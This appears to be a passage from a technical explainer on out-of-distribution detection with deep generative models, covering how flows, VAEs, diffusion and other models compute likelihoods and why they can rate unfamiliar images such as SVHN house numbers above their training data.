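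For images, a neural network makes the predictions. PixelCNN is a well-known example, and WaveNet does the same for sound. In a common design, the network gives each of the 256 possible colour values a probability, so the result is a probability rather than a density. The score for an image with 3,072 colour values is the sum of 3,072 log probabilities, which makes it a large negative number. A model that rated all 256 possibilities equally likely would give every such image a score of about −17,035. If it gave each correct value a probability of one in eight, the score would rise to about −6,388.

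The sum is exact, and in designs such as PixelCNN it takes fairly little compute, because the filter already has the whole image and the network can make all its predictions in one pass. Filtering doesn't require generating an image, which is slow because each value depends on those before it.

### Normalising flows

A normalising flow is a neural network $f$ that converts an input $x$ into an equally long list of numbers $z$. Training adjusts the network so that, for training inputs, $z$ looks like draws from a standard bell curve. The conversion must be reversible, and the change-of-variables formula then gives the density:

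$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z\big(f(x)\big) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first term is the log-density of $z$ under the standard bell curve. The second term corrects for how much the network stretches or compresses the space around $x$. The barometer filter is a flow with one step, $f(x) = (x - 1013)/10$. A reading of 1,013 becomes 0, which has a log-density of −0.92. The step compresses distances tenfold, which adds $\log(1/10)$, or −2.30. The two terms sum to −3.22, the same as before.

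For an image, the correction is the determinant of a table with 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns. Computing one directly takes roughly ten billion multiplications, so designers choose steps for which it is easy. RealNVP and Glow, two widely used flows, split the numbers into halves $x_1$ and $x_2$. A step leaves $x_1$ unchanged and uses a network to compute from it a shift $m$ and a scale $s$ for the other half:

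$$z_1 = x_1, \qquad z_2 = \big(x_2 - m(x_1)\big)\, e^{-s(x_1)}$$

The logarithm of the determinant is then minus the sum of the scales. The next step splits the numbers differently, so every number eventually changes. Scoring an image takes one pass through all the steps and gives its exact density under the fitted model. Choi and colleagues used Glow to compute exact densities for their CIFAR-10 experiments.

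A model can calculate density exactly and still misrepresent the data. RealNVP fitted the two crescents best, but it joined them with a bridge of density where there was no data, which Ruff and colleagues attribute to the design of its steps. For the coastal and plateau stations, a similar bridge would raise the scores of pressures that neither station reports. Ruff and colleagues also object that flows keep as many numbers as the input has, although photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count allows.

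### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder, or VAE, uses a shorter list of hidden numbers $z$. It assumes that each input arises in two steps: $z$ comes from a standard bell curve, and a network called the decoder turns $z$ into an input, with some random noise. Many values of $z$ could have produced the same input, so the density is an average over all of them:

$$p(x) = \int p(x \mid z)\, p(z)\, dz$$

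With a neural decoder, nobody can compute this integral exactly. Trying random values of $z$ is inefficient, because nearly all of them decode to some other image. A second network, the encoder, therefore proposes a distribution $q(z \mid x)$ of plausible values for the particular input. With it, the VAE can compute a number that is never higher than the true log-likelihood:

$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

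The first term measures how well the decoder can reproduce the input from the proposed values. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes a distribution of proposed values that differs from the standard normal distribution. Training raises this lower bound because the true log-likelihood is impractical to compute.

If the decoder in the barometer example produces $1013 + 8z$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 6, the readings still have a standard deviation of 10, because $8^2 + 6^2 = 10^2$. With a perfect encoder, the bound for 1,013 equals the true value, −3.22. A bad encoder might propose the same standard bell curve for every reading. The bound for 1,013 then falls slightly, to −3.6, but the bound for 993 falls from −5.2 to −9.2. The size of the error depends on the input, so a filter that uses the bound may rank inputs differently from one that uses the density. If the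 encoder is worst on unfamiliar inputs, the error helps the filter, but the score then partly measures the encoder's mistakes.

More computation reduces the error. The method that Choi and colleagues used for MNIST and FashionMNIST takes 16 samples of $z$ from the encoder and averages before taking the logarithm:

$$\log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{p(x \mid z_k)\, p(z_k)}{q(z_k \mid x)}, \qquad K = 16$$

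On average, this bound gets closer to the true value as $K$ grows, but each sample requires another run of the decoder. The samples are random, so the same image can get slightly different scores. Some detectors use only the original bound's first term, called the reconstruction probability. Ruff and colleagues report that this term tends to detect anomalies better than a density estimated from random values of $z$, but it does not estimate how probable the input is.

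### Flow-matching and diffusion models

Flow matching replaces the separate steps of a normalising flow with continuous movement. A neural network $u_t(x)$ gives the velocity of a point at each time $t$, and following these velocities from time 0 to time 1 turns random noise into an image. In the simplest version, training mixes an image with noise in a random proportion. It then teaches the network, without computing a likelihood, to predict the image minus the noise, which is the direction from the noise to the image.

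The filter runs the movement backwards. It starts with the input $x$, follows the velocities back to a noise point $x_0$ and adds up the divergence $\nabla \cdot u_t$ on the way. The divergence measures how fast neighbouring points spread apart. The log-likelihood is

$$\log p(x) = \log p_0(x_0) - \int_0^1 \nabla \cdot u_t(x_t)\, dt$$

For the barometer, the movement stretches a bell curve's standard deviation from 1 to 10, so the integral is $\log 10$, or 2.30. The reading of 1,013 maps back to a noise value with a log-density of −0.92. Subtracting the integral gives −3.22, as before.

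The formula is exact, but a computer has to follow the path in small steps. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) do this for small images in *The Signal in the Noise*, using a solver that adapts its step size. The network has to run at least once for each step, so scoring an image takes many times as much computation as one pass through the network. They also run some statistical tests on the noise point, which take negligible computation by comparison. Calculating the divergence exactly adds more work because it requires a derivative for each of the image's 3,072 numbers. A common shortcut estimates the divergence from random directions, which makes the score slightly random too.

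Diffusion models also turn noise into images, but they add fresh randomness along the way. They learn the direction in which the log-density rises fastest at each noise level. These directions can be used to construct a path without randomness that gives the same distribution of images. Duarte and colleagues note that the same kind of likelihood calculation therefore applies.

### Probabilistic circuits

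In a probabilistic circuit, an input node uses a simple distribution to give the probability of one variable's value, a product node multiplies the results for separate groups of variables, and a sum node takes a weighted average of alternatives. Training sets the weights and the simple distributions. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026) describe the method in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

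Consider a small circuit for two yes-or-no variables, low pressure and high humidity. Its sum node combines wet weather, with a weight of 0.3, and dry weather, with a weight of 0.7. In wet weather, pressure is low 80% of the time and humidity high 90% of the time. In dry weather, the figures are 10% and 20%. The probability of low pressure with high humidity is

$$0.3 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.23$$

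The circuit computes the result exactly in one pass from the inputs to the top. It can also score incomplete data. If the humidity sensor fails, the circuit replaces both humidity factors with 1 and gives the probability of low pressure alone, 0.31.

Each node inside a circuit also gives the probability of a smaller group of variables. Bhumika K and colleagues use these values to find which variables have changed in a batch of data. They tested their method on tabular data and MNIST, using only variables with a fixed list of possible values, so their results do not show how well circuits would filter colour photographs.

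### Why a GAN discriminator is not a density filter

A filter can score inputs with an unnormalized density. An energy-based model learns a function $E(x)$ and defines the density as $e^{-E(x)}/Z$, where $Z$ is a constant that makes the total probability 1. $Z$ is usually impractical to compute, but it is the same for every input, so ranking inputs by $-E(x)$ gives the same order as ranking them by density. Engineers can therefore set a threshold on $E(x)$ directly.

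A generative adversarial network, or GAN, looks like another shortcut. It consists of a generator, which turns noise into artificial inputs, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. The discriminator's output seems to be just what a filter needs, since it is the probability that an input is real. However, it compares two densities, that of the real data $p(x)$ and that of the generator's output $g(x)$. When training uses equal numbers of real and artificial inputs, the best possible discriminator is

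$$D(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x) + g(x)}$$

Suppose the barometer's generator is slightly wrong and produces readings with an average of 1,000 millibars and a standard deviation of 10. The best discriminator gives a reading of 1,013 a 70% chance of being real. If the input is instead the temperature of the sun, about 5,800, the discriminator gives it an almost 100% chance of being real. Both densities are almost zero there, but the real data's density is larger because its average is 13 millibars higher. A better generator does not solve the problem, because if it matches the real data perfectly, $D(x)$ is 50% for every possible input.

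Jang points out in *Uncertainty* that a discriminator's output can be arbitrary for an input from neither of the two sources it was trained to tell apart. Choi and colleagues showed this with four GANs trained on the same cloud of points. Each discriminator learned a different boundary, and none enclosed the data. Looking for disagreement among several discriminators worked much better than using one, but not as well as their method, which uses several density models.

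A GAN's generator doesn't supply a usable density either. It typically turns a short list of numbers into the much longer list that makes up an image, so its outputs lie on a thin surface within the space of all images. Almost every real photograph lies off that surface and has a density of zero. Some detectors instead search for the generator output closest to the input and measure the remaining difference. Ruff and colleagues compare these detectors to autoencoders, which are also used to score an input by how well a network can reproduce it.

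### What a density threshold assumes about bad inputs

Engineers have to set a threshold whichever density model they choose. If they are willing to reject 5% of the barometer's good readings, the threshold on the log-likelihood is −5.1, and the filter accepts readings between 993.4 and 1,032.6 millibars.

This interval, 39.2 millibars wide, is the smallest region that holds 95% of good readings. Any other region that holds 95% must leave out part of the interval and include values outside it, where the density is lower and a wider range is needed to hold the same probability. The same reasoning applies when an input has more measurements, and the filter then keeps the region with the smallest volume. For the coastal and plateau stations together, the region consists of two separate intervals. Which region is smallest depends on the coordinates used for the input, because changing them can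 enlarge some regions and shrink others.

A filter that needs only one region can be built without fitting the whole density. Ruff and colleagues describe one-class methods that fit the region's boundary directly, for example by finding a small ball that contains most of the training data. Estimating a density generally takes more data, because it amounts to finding the regions for every possible threshold at once. But with a density, engineers can change the threshold without refitting the model, and they can rank the rejected inputs by how unusual they are.

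The density filter keeps the smallest region that holds a given share of the data, but *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) points out that infinitely many other regions hold the same share. For example, a filter that rejected only readings between 1,012.4 and 1,013.6 would also lose 5% of the good ones. It would accept every reading far from the average, which seems absurd, but it would catch the barometer frozen at 1,013, which the density filter always accepts. Choosing between the two filters requires assuming something about the bad readings.

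The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, identifies the assumption. Suppose that good inputs have density $p(x)$ and bad ones have density $u(x)$. Among all filters with a given false positive rate, the one that catches the most bad inputs accepts $x$ when the ratio

$$\frac{p(x)}{u(x)}$$

is above a threshold. When $u(x)$ is constant, this is the density filter's own rule. The filter is therefore a likelihood-ratio test against bad inputs that are spread evenly over the whole range, which is the assumption that Dietterich and Tematelewo call a hack.

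If a barometer with a range of 540 to 1,100 millibars gave faulty readings spread evenly over that range, only 7% of them would fall inside the accepted interval. The density filter would catch the other 93%, and no filter that rejects 5% of good readings could catch more. The absurd filter would catch only 0.2% of the faulty readings.

In *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) also prove that a threshold on the density accepts the same inputs as the best classifier, the one that makes the fewest mistakes, for some mixture of real inputs and inputs from a reference distribution. They measure the density relative to the reference distribution, whose density takes the place of $u(x)$, so the threshold applies to the ratio $h(x) = p(x)/u(x)$. If a share $s$ of the mixture is real, then by the same Bayes' rule as for broken sensors, $x$ is more likely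 to be real than not exactly when $h(x)$ is greater than $(1-s)/s$. At the edges of the barometer's interval, $h$ is about 3.3, so the filter matches the best classifier for a stream in which only 23% of readings are good. If good readings were more common, the best classifier would accept a wider interval.

The equivalence also lets engineers compare filters without any examples of bad inputs. Steinwart and colleagues relate the classifier's error to excess mass, which is the share of good inputs that a filter accepts minus the threshold on $h$ times the share of reference inputs that it accepts. Engineers can estimate the first share from held-out good inputs and the second from the reference distribution. With a threshold of 3.3, the density filter's excess mass is about 0.72 and the absurd filter's is −2.3. The reliability of these figures depends on how suitable the reference distribution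 is, and Steinwart and colleagues observe that Gaussian mixtures and kernel estimators implicitly use a uniform one.

A better guess about the bad inputs can substantially change which inputs the filter accepts. Suppose engineers knew that the only possible fault was a barometer reporting in millimetres of mercury, with readings around 760. The best test would then accept almost everything above about 868 millibars, including a severe storm at 940. The density filter rejects that storm because it assumes that a fault could produce 940 as easily as any other number. If the guess is wrong, the specialised test does worse, because it would accept impossibly high values such as the temperature of the sun.

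The default assumption that faults are spread evenly is harder to defend for images. An image drawn uniformly at random from all possible 32-by-32-pixel images is coloured static. A perfect density model would give the best possible test for detecting static, but pictures of house numbers make up such a tiny fraction of possible images that a filter could accept all of them and still catch practically all the static.

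The link with classification suggests skipping the density and training a classifier to tell real images from static. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) explains that this would find the right region with unlimited data, but that the space of possible images is so large that filling it would take massive amounts of static. In the paper's experiments, this obstacle did not seem to apply when the bad examples were natural images. Natural images cover far less of the space than static does, but they resemble the wrong inputs that an image filter is likely to receive.

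## Why a density model can prefer unfamiliar inputs

In a 2018 study, Nalisnick and colleagues found that a density model trained on photographs can assign higher likelihoods to images of house numbers. They trained the flow model Glow on CIFAR-10 and expressed its scores in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of values in an image, so a lower score means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension, and house numbers from the SVHN dataset averaged 2.389. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the difference of 1.075 adds up to about 3,300 bits, so a typical house number had a density about $10^{994}$ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image.

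### How widespread the reversal is

Nalisnick and colleagues also found the reversal with a PixelCNN and a VAE, and with models trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST. Glow models trained on CelebA or ImageNet gave SVHN a higher likelihood too. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models made almost no difference, and stopping training early would not have helped, because SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout. Around the same time, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich reported that PixelCNN++, a later autoregressive model, was also unreliable at detecting outliers.

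*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) measured the AUROC of plain log-likelihood with Glow. Bomatter and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with a flow-matching model.

| Training data | OOD data | Glow (Kirichenko and colleagues) | Flow matching (Bomatter and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.055 | 0.105 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.529 | 0.496 |
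| CelebA | SVHN | 0.064 | 0.179 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.691 | 0.728 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.991 | 0.980 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.999 |

An AUROC of 0.105 means that the CIFAR-10 image gets a more suspicious score than the house number in almost 90% of pairs, so the newer model is hardly better. Any explanation has to account for why the failure runs in only one direction. When trained on SVHN, both models detect the other two datasets almost perfectly.

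### A stuck sensor with the best possible score

A reversal can occur even when the density model is exactly right. Take the barometer with an average of 1,013 millibars and a standard deviation of 10, and let the filter score 30 readings at a time, far enough apart to be independent. If $z_i$ is the distance of reading $i$ from the average in standard deviations, the log-likelihood of the sequence is

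$$\log p(x) = -30\log\left(10\sqrt{2\pi}\right) - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{30} z_i^2 \approx -96.6 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{30} z_i^2$$

If the barometer is stuck at 1,013, every $z_i$ is zero and the sequence scores −96.6, the highest score possible. With a working barometer, $z_i^2$ averages 1, so the sum of the squares is about 30 and the score is about −111.6. The stuck sequence's density is therefore about 3.3 million times higher. A filter that rejects 5% of good sequences would have its threshold near −118.5 and would accept the stuck sequence.

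But a working barometer almost never produces such a sequence. The chance that all 30 readings fall within one millibar of the average is about $10^{-33}$. Each reading in the sequence is ordinary by itself, but together they vary less than real pressure does.

The same thing happens with any long list of independent draws from a standard bell curve. The squared distance of the list from the centre is $\sum z_i^2$, which averages $d$ for $d$ draws, so the distance itself is close to $\sqrt{d}$. The density is highest at the centre, but there is very little space there. Further out, the density falls while the available space grows, and the probability of a distance $r$ depends on both:

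$$P(r) \propto r^{d-1} e^{-r^2/2}$$

The most likely distance of a sample from the centre of a $d$-dimensional standard Gaussian is $\sqrt{d-1}$, and when $d$ is large, nearly all samples lie in a thin shell of radius about $\sqrt{d}$. Choi and colleagues give the example of 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, where the radius is 28. The density at the centre is about $10^{170}$ times that in the shell, but the chance that a sample falls within half that radius is below $10^{-108}$. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) illustrates this with a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image, which has the highest density even though samples never resemble it.

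### Typical sets

The region where samples actually fall is the typical set. For a single input, its definition compares the log-likelihood with the entropy $H$, which is the average of $-\log p(x)$ over the distribution:

$$\left|-\log p(x) - H\right| \le \epsilon$$

For the 30 readings, $H$ is 111.6. The sequence stuck at 1,013 has $-\log p(x) = 96.6$, so it lies outside the typical set if $\epsilon$ is less than 15.

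One explanation of the reversal is that house numbers, like this sequence, have a high density but lie outside the typical set. This would explain why a model trained on CIFAR-10 gives house numbers a high likelihood but doesn't seem to generate any. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) also starts from the observation that a model's typical set and its densest region may not coincide.

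The shell explanation can be checked in a flow such as Glow, which should map CIFAR-10 images to points about $\sqrt{3072}$, or 55.4, from the centre. Choi and colleagues found that Glow placed CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA images at average distances between 42 and 54, so even familiar images missed the expected shell. Nalisnick and colleagues split Glow's log-likelihood into its two terms. House numbers scored slightly lower than CIFAR-10 images on the first term, which rewards closeness to the centre, but higher overall because of the second, which corrects for stretching. These results rule out the simplest version of the explanation, in which house numbers merely land too close to the centre, but not a version in which the typical set is defined by the log-likelihood of the whole image.

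Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, object that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which is about 850 billion times more probable than any particular sequence with 75 heads. The typical set excludes the all-heads sequence because its members have close to 75 heads. But replacing one 75-head sequence in the set with the all-heads sequence would keep the set the same size and make it slightly more probable. The set's small size and high total probability therefore can't be the reason for excluding the all-heads sequence.

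Li and colleagues also note that a point at the centre of the shell looks odd when judged by its distance from the centre, but its average coordinate is zero, as expected. The stuck barometer likewise has the expected average but no spread. An engineer would check the spread because they know from experience with faults, not from the density, that sensors get stuck.

A test based on the typical set also misses some stuck sensors. If the barometer sticks at 1,003 millibars, each $z_i^2$ is 1 and the sequence scores −111.6, exactly the average score for a working barometer.

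### Narrow distributions and simple images

Nalisnick and colleagues offer a more specific explanation, that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but SVHN's values vary less. Suppose a damped barometer's readings still average 1,013 millibars but have a standard deviation of 1 instead of 10. They cluster at the peak of the density, so they score higher on average than good readings.

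For a version of Glow in which the stretching is the same for every image, Nalisnick and colleagues derived an approximate formula for the gap in average log-likelihood between the two datasets. The formula multiplies the differences between the datasets' variances by quantities that can't be negative. SVHN has the smaller variance in all three colour channels, so the formula predicts that a model trained on CIFAR-10 will give SVHN higher likelihoods, whatever the model's parameters are. It also predicts that a model trained on SVHN will give CIFAR-10 lower likelihoods, because CIFAR-10 has the larger variance. The formula assumes that the datasets have equal averages and approximates the log-likelihood with a quadratic, but it correctly predicted that moving all pixel values towards mid-grey, which reduces their variance, would raise the likelihood of both datasets.

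A more general formula comes from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, use it to compare the average scores of in-distribution inputs from $P$ and OOD inputs from $Q$ under a model $p_\theta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta(x)] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta(x)] = \mathrm{KL}(Q\|p_\theta) - \mathrm{KL}(P\|p_\theta) + H(Q) - H(P)$$

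A filter needs the left side to be positive. The first term helps because it grows as the OOD inputs differ more from the model. But if $Q$ has much lower entropy than $P$, the last two terms can outweigh it. With the damped barometer and a perfect model, the first term is 1.81 per reading, the second is zero and the entropy difference is −2.30. The total is about −0.5, so each damped reading scores about 0.5 higher, and a sequence of 30 scores about 15 higher.

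We can roughly repeat this calculation for images using the results for Glow. The CIFAR-10 model averaged 3.464 bits on new CIFAR-10 images, which estimates $H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P\|p_\theta)$. A Glow model trained on SVHN averaged 2.057 bits on new SVHN images, which estimates $H(Q)$. The CIFAR-10 model averaged 2.389 bits on SVHN, so $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|p_\theta)$ is about $2.389 - 2.057 = 0.332$. The total is $0.332 + 2.057 - 3.464 = -1.075$, the gap that Nalisnick and colleagues observed.

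These figures may also explain why the model never seems to produce images of house numbers. Each such image is more probable under the model than a CIFAR-10 image, but there are far fewer of them. At 0.332 bits for each of an image's 3,072 values, their combined probability under the model is about $2^{-1020}$, or $10^{-307}$.

For a single image, simplicity is the counterpart of low entropy. According to Bomatter and colleagues, Serrà and colleagues found that likelihood correlates strongly with how much an ordinary image format such as PNG can compress an image. In Nalisnick and colleagues' tests, images of a single colour received the highest likelihoods, at 0.589 bits. Bomatter and colleagues' flow-matching model had the same bias and gave the highest likelihoods to images with plain backgrounds. When they tested altered CIFAR-10 photographs, likelihood separated those with added random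 noise from intact ones with an AUROC of 1.00. For Gaussian blur the AUROC was 0.20, which means that a blurred photograph usually received a higher likelihood than an intact one. A filter that rejects low-likelihood images would therefore fail to catch the blur from a lens that slowly loses focus.

Kim and Yoon tested the role of entropy by adding faint random noise to SVHN images. As the noise increased, the AUROC of Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA rose steadily, approaching 1 at a noise standard deviation of about 0.01. Noise raises entropy, but it also makes the images less like any real photograph, so the first term of the formula may have grown as well. Damage to the content can't be the whole reason, though, because replacing an image with a single colour destroys its content and yet raises its likelihood.

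### High density in a thin region

Kamkari and colleagues (2024) describe simplicity in terms of local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which samples vary near a given point. As Bomatter and colleagues summarise the idea, a region where this dimension is low is so thin that it can have a very high density and still contain almost no probability.

A barometer can get stuck at any pressure, but its 30 readings are then nearly equal, so the possible stuck sequences lie close to a line in 30-dimensional space. Suppose that stuck barometers produced one in a million training sequences, that their readings jitter by 0.1 millibars, and that the model learned this distribution perfectly. A typical stuck sequence would then score about +6, compared with −111.6 for a good one. Its density would be about $10^{51}$ times higher, even though the model would generate a stuck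 sequence only once in a million attempts.

The example also shows that a few bad inputs in the training data can greatly harm a density filter. But CIFAR-10 is not known to contain house numbers, so something else must explain why the models give them any appreciable density.

### What flows learn from pixels

Kirichenko and colleagues looked for an explanation in how flows compute the density. In each step of RealNVP or Glow, the shift acts as a prediction of one part of the image from the other. Stretching what is left after the shift increases the likelihood through the second term of the flow's formula, but reduces the first term by pushing the result away from the centre. If the prediction is accurate, little is left, so the flow can stretch it a lot with only a small reduction in the first term. An image therefore gets a high likelihood when half of its pixels are easy to predict from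 the rest.

In RealNVP, the two parts often form a checkerboard, so each pixel to be predicted has known neighbours. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, whatever the photograph shows. A network can learn this rule from photographs of frogs and trucks and apply it to photographs of house numbers, where it works even better because large areas have one colour. Kirichenko and colleagues showed that a flow trained only on FashionMNIST could predict the missing pixels of MNIST digits very well.

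Kirichenko and colleagues then stopped the flow from using neighbours by making it predict the bottom half of an image from the top half, and the top from the bottom. The first step predicted the bottom of a digit poorly, as expected, but the next step surprisingly reconstructed the top almost perfectly. They explain that the first step had stored information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second step had learned to decode it. Like the rule about neighbours, this method works on images outside the flow's training data.

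If these shortcuts cause the reversal, blocking them should reduce it. Kirichenko and colleagues blocked them by forcing each prediction through a short list of numbers. With lists of 10, 50 or 100 numbers, flows trained on FashionMNIST gave MNIST a lower likelihood than their own training data. The change helped less for flows trained on CelebA, which still gave SVHN a slightly higher likelihood than the faces. The experiment supports their explanation but doesn't show that it is complete.

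Flows have enough capacity to distinguish CIFAR-10 from SVHN. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of SVHN, it separated the two clearly. But it gave CelebA about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10, so it had learned to reject SVHN's house numbers rather than unfamiliar images in general.

PixelCNNs and VAEs don't have these prediction steps, so their reversals need a broader explanation. A PixelCNN still predicts each pixel from others nearby and can exploit the same local regularities. Li and colleagues found similar behaviour in a large diffusion model trained on ImageNet. When they added noise to pictures of textures, the model often restored them accurately, even though its training data didn't include them. Its approximate likelihood was very poor at detecting the textures but reasonably good at detecting photographs of plants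 and animals.

### Errors in the estimated density

Even a perfect model would fail to reject the stuck sensor's readings, but models of photographs are imperfect. Zhang and colleagues argue that errors in these models cause the reversal in images. Nobody would expect the process behind CIFAR-10 to produce a house number, even with unlimited samples, so the true density of house numbers should be zero and a perfect model would reject them all.

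*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) illustrates this kind of error with a bell curve fitted to data that isn't bell-shaped. The curve gives its highest likelihood to a highly atypical value, just as the single bell curve for the coastal and plateau stations peaks at a pressure that neither station reports.

The error that makes a flexible model prefer unfamiliar inputs can be too small to notice. Zhang and colleagues imagine a process that produces one million different items equally often and never produces 10,000 others. A slightly wrong model moves 1% of the probability to these impossible items. Each impossible item then has a probability of $10^{-6}$, which is higher than the $0.99 \times 10^{-6}$ left for each real item. Yet 99% of the model's samples are still real items, and its average log-likelihood on real items has only fallen from −13.8155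 to −13.8256. With 100 impossible items instead of 10,000, moving 0.01% of the probability would be enough.

This fits the estimate for Glow. If house numbers take up only $10^{-307}$ of the probability, removing that probability from them would not measurably improve the likelihood of CIFAR-10 images. Maximum likelihood heavily penalises a low density on a real image but doesn't directly penalise a high density elsewhere, so the training objective barely rewards removing it. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density, there is another with the same values on every training example and an arbitrarily high density on any other finite set of inputs. Both densities have the same training score, so which one training produces depends on the model's design.

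Zhang and colleagues also object that the typical-set explanation requires house numbers to be possible CIFAR-10 images. If they are, no filter could separate the two datasets perfectly, since the same image might come from either. This is right in principle, but the unavoidable error may be tiny. A working barometer can also produce the stuck sequence, but the chance is so small that an engineer can ignore it.

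Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test whether the true density of house numbers is zero, because the true density is unknown. If camera noise follows a bell curve, for example, every image has a density above zero. Their explanation is still the more plausible one for SVHN, because the restricted flows and the deliberately trained ones show that the same kind of model can represent densities that rank the images correctly. The explanation doesn't apply to the stuck and damped barometers.

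### No score detects every kind of bad input

Zhang and colleagues prove that, even with the true density, no score computed from a single input works against every possible source of bad inputs. Their proof relies on the score being a single number. Inputs that differ in other ways can have the same score, and a bad source may produce only some of those inputs.

In one of their examples, a good input is a pair of independent numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The bad source draws the same kind of pair but flips the sign of the second number whenever the two signs differ, so its numbers always have the same sign. The flip doesn't change the pair's distance from the origin, and the log-likelihood depends only on that distance. Good and bad inputs therefore have the same distribution of scores, and the AUROC is 0.5. A typicality test does no better because it is computed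 from the same log-likelihood. A different score would detect this source but miss another.

The theorem implies that a claim to detect OOD inputs is incomplete unless it specifies which ones. Filters can still be useful, since engineers never need to catch every imaginable fault.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh argue in *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* that density is an unsound measure of strangeness even when the model is perfect. Converting millibars to bars multiplies every density by the same factor, so the order of the readings stays the same. But a conversion can also stretch some parts of the scale more than others. For a single measurement and an increasing function $f$, the change-of-variables formula behind normalising flows gives the new density as

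$$p_{\text{new}}(f(x)) = \frac{p(x)}{f'(x)}$$

Suppose an engineer replaces each pressure with its percentile, the share of a working barometer's readings that fall below it. A reading of 1,013 becomes 0.5, a storm reading of 980 becomes about 0.0005, and the mistaken 760 becomes about $10^{-141}$. The slope $f'(x)$ of this function is the density $p(x)$, so the new density is 1 for every reading. The engineer could still convert every percentile back to a pressure, but a density filter can no longer separate the mistaken reading from a normal one, and a typicality test gives every reading the same score.

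Other coordinates reverse the order. If $f'(x) = p(x)^2$, the new density is $1/p(x)$, and the reading in the wrong unit gets a much higher density than the average one. Le Lan and Dinh show how to construct coordinates that produce any desired ranking, even for inputs with many numbers, by changing only one of them. In contrast, they note, the best classifier given unlimited data gives the same answers however the input is encoded, and they think an anomaly detector should too.

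The mismatch between a Gaussian's densest region and its shell depends on coordinates in the same way. In coordinates that give each point's distance from the centre and its direction, the density gains a factor of $r^{d-1}$, which makes it zero at the centre and highest near the shell. The densest region and the typical set then roughly agree.

Pixel values are also a convention, and Le Lan and Dinh point out that people train classifiers on JPEG data and other encodings, so strange coordinates are not enough reason to dismiss the argument. Zhang and colleagues raise a better objection. If the true density of an input is zero, it stays zero in any coordinates, so the argument does not apply to inputs that the process can never produce.

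The effect of encoding on density can't fully explain the reversal in images. The PixelCNN that Nalisnick and colleagues tested assigns each image a probability, not a density, and re-encoding the images would leave those probabilities unchanged. The PixelCNN still rated house numbers above CIFAR-10 images. The encoding argument shows that low density alone is not evidence of a fault, but this failure has another cause.

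A ratio of two densities avoids the problem because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor. In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik therefore defend likelihood ratios as a principled method rather than just a fix.

### When a better density makes a worse filter

Li and colleagues start from the same kind of ratio, $p(x|\text{OOD})/p(x)$. A density model estimates only the denominator, so a better estimate doesn't necessarily make a better filter.

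Their example also works with barometers. Suppose a faulty sensor reads 20 millibars too high, so its readings average 1,033 with the usual standard deviation of 10. A filter with the correct density, centred on 1,013, has an AUROC of about 0.86. If the density is mistakenly centred on 993, the AUROC rises to about 0.92, practically the best any score can achieve. The wrong model does better because it scores only high readings as unusual, while the correct one also scores low readings as unusual, and this fault makes low readings rarer. The wrong model would do very badly on a sensor that reads too low.

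Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the effect with images. They treated one Glow model as the true source of good images, so they knew the exact density, and trained a second on 40,000 samples from the first. The exact density detected CelebA faces with an AUROC of 0.96, while the second model's less accurate density reached 0.98.

Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian mixture to features from an ImageNet classifier, then worsened the fit by gradually making the Gaussians more spherical. The likelihood of familiar images fell, but detection of images from new classes improved at every step. With RealNVP models of different sizes trained on CelebA, detection of CIFAR-10 images first improved as the likelihood rose, but eventually got worse. Engineers therefore can't find the best filter by choosing the model that gives familiar inputs the highest likelihood.

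Density models can fail partly because they record distinctions that don't matter to the user. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If it contains as many dogs as cats and every breed of a species is equally common, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model that learns the breeds accurately would rate every dog as far more suspicious than every cat, but this difference doesn't help detect an unfamiliar input such as an airplane.

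### Why the reversal is rare in tabular data

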